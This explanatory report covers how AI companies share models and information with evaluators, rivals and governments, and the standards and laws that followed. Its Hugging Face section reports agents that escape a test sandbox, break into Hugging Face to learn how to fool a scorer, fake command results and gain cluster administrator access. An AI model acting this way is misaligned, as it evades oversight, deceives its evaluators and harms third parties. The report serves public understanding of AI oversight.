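If an engineer mentioned to Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find proof in the records it can see or ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said. Some employees might keep quiet because of this rule. But the rule has a legitimate use, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as fact.

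OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors would get "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also agreed not to hide information simply because it was unfavourable, although it can withhold it to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing isn't technically feasible.

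The agreements improve on the summer pilot, when the evaluators couldn't even disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. But they don't provide employee-like access, because an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to colleagues about work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and reaches the same conclusion. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still meet the pledge later, since it describes these agreements as a first phase.

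### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American companies have accepted some outside testing, but it is less clear how much they would allow. Google and Meta opened internal models to METR for the Frontier Risk Report. METR didn't name xAI among the participants, though xAI has supported METR's work in other ways. All three companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. It is unclear whether any of them has embedded evaluators. Musk's comment that "Dario is right" didn't commit xAI to anything specific.

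The companies deal differently with the government. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed by May 2026 to let CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examine their models before release. Meta wasn't among them, although it had recently shown its best internal model to a nonprofit that many accelerationists regard as an opponent.

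### Government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda without legal force that gave the institute access to models before and after release. When the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

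The testing grew despite Lutnick's attack on safety rules. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the latest agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

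A likely reason is that officials who dislike talk of AI safety still want to know whether a model could help an enemy attack the United States. Describing joint testing as national security work gave them a way to support it. A national security focus leaves out some questions that safety researchers want answered, such as how a company supervises its own agents.

In September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic had earlier failed to share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and given no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

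The administration reversed its position in October after British lobbying. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. He also said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The companies had worked with the institute for years, so the episode shows that a government can stop a tester and a company from cooperating even when they trust each other.

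Another problem is that a company may be less willing to share its secrets with testers close to the government if it fears that politicians will use the results against it. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says this raised concerns about the centre's independence. Anthropic has particular reason to care, because the Pentagon blacklisted it earlier that year.

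### How the accidents of 2026 affected testing

During the summer, some AI systems escaped from test environments and broke into real computer systems, including Hugging Face's. At least in public, Anthropic and OpenAI then became more willing to let outside evaluators in, even though the evaluators could find more to criticize. Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had emerged and Anthropic had made its own proposal for embedded evaluators.

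The government also responded to the attacks, completing a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities within weeks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published it. A secret framework can help companies and officials work together, but outsiders can't judge whether its tests are any good.

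OpenAI also had legal reasons to seem open. California sued the company the same week as the November agreements, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro interpreted OpenAI's mention of the White House Accord as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act, which goes further than what the company wrote. Lawsuits could also make companies more guarded, because a plaintiff might use an evaluator's findings as evidence.

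The accidents also changed ideas about how to test. In October about 400 scientists called for companies to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Disconnecting a model would make testing safer, but evaluators could no longer work on it remotely. They would have to go to wherever the company kept it, which would give the company more control over their work.

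### Why companies limit access

Commercial secrecy explains many of the limits. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its rivals, although it says it will generally try to share such details when they are important enough. Even METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. The companies also discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

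Security is hard to separate from commercial secrecy, because a stolen model could help both criminals and competitors. Security is a good reason to keep computers on the premises or leave dangerous details out of a public report, but it doesn't explain why a company would want to approve an evaluator's opinions.

Ideological hostility explains much less, at least for the companies. Online attacks on METR and the rest of the AI safety field rose sharply in September, yet Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR more access over the next two months. Hostility could still matter indirectly if officials punished a company for working with evaluators they disliked, but there is no sign of this in the reported negotiations. The government imposed the temporary ban on sharing models with Britain and gave security as its reason.

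Companies may also fear embarrassment. This would explain why some wanted control over whole reports when a short list of forbidden subjects could have protected their trade secrets. It might also explain why OpenAI restricts conversations with employees and keeps assessors out of Slack, though both restrictions protect trade secrets too. METR's proposal for private interviews would help distinguish the two motives. OpenAI could forbid its staff to discuss a few technical secrets and let them talk freely about everything else. If it still insisted on choosing whom the evaluators could meet, fear of embarrassment would be the more likely explanation.

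## Sharing information

Outsiders can learn about a company's models without testing them. Companies can warn one another, tell investigators and governments what went wrong, and publish research with outside scientists. Employees can also go to the public. Trade secrets hinder all of these. Competition law mainly restricts what rival companies can tell each other, while employment contracts mainly limit what staff can tell outsiders. Some details could help a criminal make a weapon or break into a computer system. A company that admits a fault also risks public criticism and lawsuits from the people it harmed.

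### Between rival companies

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel through which AI companies can warn each other of dangers. All its members signed a voluntary agreement to use it in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards
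- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, and who might be behind them
- capabilities that could do great harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and acting without human control

In June 2026 the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Only members take part in the agreement, so it leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, as well as evaluators, universities and governments. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

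The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Forum says it wants to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, and it worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle the scope and legal protections. Rivals that told each other their prices or release dates could break competition law, and a company that shared its training methods would give away its main commercial advantage. The agreement's three categories avoid most of these problems, but they also leave out much of what a safety researcher would want to know, such as how well a company supervises its own agents.

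It is hard to tell how much the companies use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 says that members have shared information of the agreed kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum used some of it to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. But the update doesn't say how many warnings the companies exchanged, and it gives no example of a company fixing a fault that another had reported. The companies fund the Forum, so its account of its success isn't strong evidence. The full agreement isn't public, as a reader pointed out in a discussion titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't see whether a member faces any penalty for not reporting a danger. There is probably no penalty, since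 the sharing is voluntary.

The most specific report of companies sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum concerns a commercial threat. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting "adversarial distillation" by Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a post of advice for AI customers that cites Bloomberg. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a developer copy abilities it didn't pay to create. The three companies were bitter competitors, but the same outsiders were harming all of them, and sharing ways to detect distillation didn't require any of them to admit a fault.

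Information about jailbreaks is also fairly easy to share. A trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a company that passes on a warning can expect useful ones in return. Dangerous capabilities are harder to discuss, because a company that tells its rivals its new model can carry out a complex cyberattack also reveals how advanced the model is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, developers who know that a rival is close behind take fewer precautions. The Forum could reduce this risk by describing the danger and the remedy without naming the company, though with so few members the others might guess which one it was.

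### Research that rivals publish together

Companies can avoid some of these difficulties by publishing research that reveals none of their secrets. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and outside researchers wrote a paper together about monitoring models' chains of thought. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the work and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. All three later joined OpenAI.

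The paper argues that because many models work through hard problems in writing, people or automated monitors can read that writing and may catch a plan to cheat or do harm before the model acts on it. The method is imperfect because a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer. It could also stop working if developers train models to reason in a form that people can't read, perhaps because it is faster. The paper therefore asks developers to measure how well they can monitor each model's reasoning, and to take this into account when they train and release models.

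The companies gave up very little by taking part. They had already adopted written reasoning because it made models better at mathematics and coding. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the safety benefit a "happy coincidence". The paper's recommendations were not binding, and no company had to describe an unreleased system. The paper still shows that researchers at competing companies can publicly agree with outside researchers about a technical danger.

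Agreement became harder in 2026, when some people in the industry discussed designs for models that would reason longer and write less of it down. Balesni and others then wanted companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can't see, and the designs in question were among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets.

Work that falls between a general paper and a trade secret may never reach other companies. The reader who discussed the Forum suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share a worrying result privately with other laboratories even if they would not let them publish it. The result would then reach people who could act on it, but not evaluators and university researchers, who might find a mistake in it or a better remedy.

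### Trusting evaluators with secrets

A company that shares confidential material with an evaluator has to trust the evaluator's discretion and computer security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains how the organization tries to earn this trust. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even among its own staff. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made the model.

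New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns them about less obvious leaks. For example, confirming that METR doesn't have access to one company's model helps a listener work out which model it does have access to, and betting on a prediction market could reveal what an employee knows about a coming release.

These precautions keep useful information from the public. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information and, outside official communications, to avoid sweeping claims such as that no laboratory is close to a certain ability. The people best placed to correct a company's exaggerations therefore often have to keep quiet. Without such a rule, though, companies might show METR less.

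METR (2026) also disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill with it. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Companies therefore have reason to worry about sharing information even with an evaluator they trust to be honest.

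### The Hugging Face investigation

The fullest example of a company sharing information with outsiders after an accident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running an internal test of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each problem, an AI agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some may have no solution.

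OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But the agents could download software through Artifactory, a program hosted on OpenAI's own network, and agents in earlier training runs had used it as a message board since May. On 8 July, agents in the ExploitGym test started a new board there and again found a way to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found exposed login credentials online for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

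Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own models were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later a security alert set off an investigation, and on 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

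An earlier warning hadn't been passed on even within OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. When agents' activity crashed Artifactory in early July, the leaders who handled the problem didn't understand that agents had been communicating. They had the software rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests. An agreement between companies to share warnings couldn't have helped here, because OpenAI hadn't recognized the danger.

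OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, reported their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

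OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice when gaps appeared in the data. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, compared with about 285 in the first set. Wijk and colleagues say this led them to revise the report substantially. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit, so the later invitations suggest it wanted more than a favourable headline.

The table compares OpenAI's (2026) public statement of 21 July, including the updates it added that month, with what the outside team reported.

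| Question | OpenAI in July | Outside team in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | A combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one | About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Did the agents work together? | Not mentioned | About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
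| Did they tamper with records? | Not mentioned | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results of commands |

The most important correction concerns why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the new message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any problem. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they reasoned as if the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the break-in gained them nothing. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that Platformer had attributed the break-in to a search for answers until the outside report appeared.

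This matters for safety because the two motives need different remedies. Better protection of the answers would stop an agent that is looking for them, but it would do little about hundreds of agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive whoever checks their work.

Some of what the table shows may be honest delay. OpenAI was still investigating in July, and it revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. In its own report, published the same day as the outside team's, OpenAI also said that agents already had the flags. But the outside team's work informed that report, so nobody can say how much of this OpenAI would have found or published on its own.

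The outsiders' view was limited too. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. They say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions, and they noted one, about how the unreleased model had been trained and used. They couldn't run that model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, which were far too many for three people to read, and they admit they can't rule out that it misled them about agents like itself.

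The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and what happened after 13 July. OpenAI has disclosed that between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters, but has said little more about it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that agents with such access could have set up copies of themselves to keep running in secret, though he doubted that they had. METR had warned of this danger in its Frontier Risk Report, but the outside team had no chance to look for it.

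A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies won't grant it. That would be better for the public, but it doesn't mean METR and Redwood should have refused OpenAI's terms. No law required OpenAI to let anyone in, and without METR and Redwood the public would probably know less about the agents' motives and the faked records.

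### When critics use an admission

OpenAI's openness led to alarm and legal trouble. Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, told the *Journal* that the METR report shocked him, and he resigned within two weeks of its publication, warning about the whole industry. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the state attorney general's office, OpenAI has admitted the 80 losses of control cited in California's November lawsuit. An OpenAI spokesman complained that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

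Other companies could easily conclude from the lawsuit that they should admit less, but saying too little also carries legal risk. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of misleading consumers and the public, so reassuring statements are risky too. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI could hardly have kept the main event secret once the victim had announced the attack.

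Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, could have exploited the admission more than it did. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that no laboratory had a robust solution and that Anthropic should act as if the accident "had happened to us". It is easier for a company to be generous about a weakness it shares, but companies will keep reporting their accidents only if people respond this way.

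Governments could make it safer for companies to share information by limiting how they use what a company volunteers. Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a company might informally brief an agency about a new capability or an early result from its own tests, and calls for clearer legal protection for those who share. This is reasonable if the protection covers only the briefing itself. If it also covered the underlying facts, a company could escape a lawsuit by disclosing them before anyone investigated, leaving the people it had harmed without compensation.

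### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them dealt closely with outside researchers. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was trying to get companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and discussed this with Greenblatt, who had written a similar proposal.

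On 1 September *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused. Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. *Hindustan Times* reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used the messaging app Signal with a setting that deletes messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*, and METR has since hired him.

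The researchers deny leaking anything. The Indian Express (2026) quotes Korbak, who says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

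According to Financial Express, Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It alleges a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter, and says it didn't punish them for raising concerns. It later alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but still gave no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.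 She also said that the company didn't object to Wang's access to the email account in itself.

Both sides agree that Korbak talked to METR as part of an investigation that OpenAI had authorized, that he used Signal for some of his conversations with Greenblatt, and that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. They disagree about whether any of the dismissed employees passed on secrets, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct.

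Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the first point, because the company hasn't published its evidence and the deleted messages can't be checked. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is a fair defence, but the practice also removed records that might have cleared him.

Some evidence about motive supports each side. All three had publicly criticized the direction of AI development, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. In April 2024 the company dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal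 Chats*. thezvi finds credible Aschenbrenner's claim that the real reason was a security warning he had taken to the board.

However, Wang's best-known act of dissent was signing the July letter about slowing AI development, which Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. This makes it less likely that the company dismissed people merely for holding such views. Privacy and employment law also give an honest employer reasons to say little. The evidence neither establishes retaliation nor rules it out.

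The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside evaluation, but it hasn't done so. METR published the results of its summer test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

Their other fear, that colleagues would stop talking, is harder to dismiss. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports their view that the dismissals had weakened a culture of open disagreement. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to outside groups or raise concerns. This is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but one would expect such fear even if OpenAI acted for good reasons. Employees who don't know what conduct led to the dismissals will avoid anything that might resemble it, including conversations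 the company wants them to have.

OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by setting out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations, as they asked in their letter. The November agreement with Apollo Research partly does this by listing approved employees. Its rule for everyone else is also clear, but discouraging.

### What employees may tell the public

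Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salaries. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. The company said that it had never carried out the threat, and it released former employees from the promise.

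The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they worried about weren't illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. If those methods failed and someone went public, companies shouldn't punish them. They accepted that employees should still protect trade secrets.

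California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as an event that could kill more than 50 people, even if the company has broken no law. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

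The law can protect what an employee tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not what they tell reporters or private evaluators. The law may have protected Balesni's warnings to executives about unreadable models, if what he described met its definition of a catastrophic danger. It would not have protected what he sent to Greenblatt or what Korbak told METR, however useful either was for safety.

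The limit is there for a good reason. If the law let employees give confidential material to anyone who claims to study AI safety, stealing from the company would be easy, and most executives would respond by telling their staff less. But METR and Apollo already work inside OpenAI under contracts that require them to protect its secrets. Lawmakers could add such evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell about a danger, and the evaluators could investigate before anything became public.

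## Agreeing on common standards

A common standard is a safety rule or practice that several companies accept. They may promise to follow it, sign a code of practice that public officials have organized, or obey a statute. A promise needs the most trust between rivals, because each company judges for itself whether it has kept its word. A code needs less if a regulator can ask signatories for evidence. A statute with inspections and fines needs the least because the state can punish companies that cheat, but everyone then has to trust the state to use its power fairly.

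Companies sign promises quickly but fight over statutes for years, probably because promises require so little of them. This suggests that distrust between rivals is not the main obstacle to common standards. If it were, companies would find statutes easiest to accept, because statutes also bind their rivals.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to explain when the risk from a model would become intolerable and how it would keep the risk below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so.

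As written, this promise was stronger than what most later laws require. Companies could easily accept it because each chose its own thresholds and nobody could fine them for choosing lenient ones. In December 2025 METR compared the safety policies of the 12 companies that had published one, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had no policy that METR counted. Most of the policies named dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, that would require stronger safeguards. They also described how the companies would protect model weights and when they might stop a deployment. METR compared only documents, so its work shows how similar the companies' stated rules had become but gives little evidence of whether the companies followed them.

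### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Before Seoul, Anthropic had promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

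The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that a unilateral pause wouldn't help anyone while competitors kept going. Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

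Critics could add that the old pledge was likely to matter only when competitors were close behind. A pledge that lapses in those conditions gives rivals no reason to think Anthropic will hold back, so it can't help them hold back either. The danger of stopping alone is also a better argument for a rule that binds everyone than for no rule.

Nine months later, with OpenAI close behind, Anthropic did delay its next flagship model, which shows that a company can slow down without a pledge requiring it to. But Dario Amodei presents this and the company's other voluntary measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so competitors can't count on Anthropic to do the same next time.

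### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, who are expected to assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and usually to bring in outside evaluators.

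| Company | Response in summer 2025 | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all of it | Broad support for a common European framework |
| Google | Signed all of it | Feared that the rules would slow Europe's AI development or expose trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Called the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach |
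| Meta | Refused | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |

The drafters published several versions, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on them. An early draft required every developer of a very capable model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but a later one made this optional. Companies found the shorter list of required assessments easier to accept, while civil society groups complained that the drafters had weakened protection for people's rights. The final text therefore did more to address the concerns of researchers who worry about catastrophe than of those who study present harms.

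xAI's choice is hard to explain by hostility to AI safety, because it accepted the safety chapter and refused the others. Copyright rules could have limited the data it trains on. Meta's refusal didn't free it from the Act either. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. With a law behind it, the code needs much less trust than the Seoul commitments did.

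### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The two bills also shared many opponents, so comparing them is a good way to see what made agreement possible.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
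| Outside audits | Required every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training the model, if it caused serious harm | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who carries the heaviest duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

SB 1047's supporters included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and several AI safety groups. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Google opposed it. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Critics feared that developers who published their models' weights would be held responsible for what other people did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought this would hurt universities and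 small companies.

After Anthropic suggested amendments, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though a later post in the company's name, archived by The Code, describes its position as "ambivalent". Most of the other opponents continued to oppose the bill. Newsom vetoed it, saying that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings.

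He then asked a group of experts for advice and made Li one of its leaders. Their report recommended making companies disclose more. Wiener built SB 53 around that advice and dropped a proposal for compulsory audits from 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of its own, and Meta called the finished law a positive step. Technology trade groups still objected.

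The mood hadn't improved by the time Newsom signed SB 53. Accelerationist investors had launched Leading the Future a month earlier, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering a few weeks later. But the new bill mainly required companies to publish what the largest of them were already writing. Involving Li, a prominent opponent of the old bill, in the new one's design was a way of building trust and probably helped too. Because the requirements became so much lighter at the same time, though, nobody can say how much difference Li's role made.

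Disclosure rules also fall short if companies file one policy with the state and follow another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will do this. A company might have innocent reasons to keep a legal filing separate, but a regulator who reads only the filing may learn less than the law's supporters hoped.

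### Other states and the federal override

Other states took up the subject in 2026, including Illinois with SB 315 and Utah with HB 286. The Utah bill, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill did not pass the Senate. In June Fiefia unseated a senator of his own party with 69.5% of the vote.

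The companies and investors who oppose state rules prefer a federal law that overrides them, which is called preemption. They argue that 50 sets of rules cost too much, especially for small firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

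Their opponents include state lawmakers of both parties, privacy groups and much of the AI safety field. They say an override would remove the only binding rules Americans have. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

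The next summer the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The threat of litigation may have been enough to make lawmakers weaken the law, though they could have had their own reasons.

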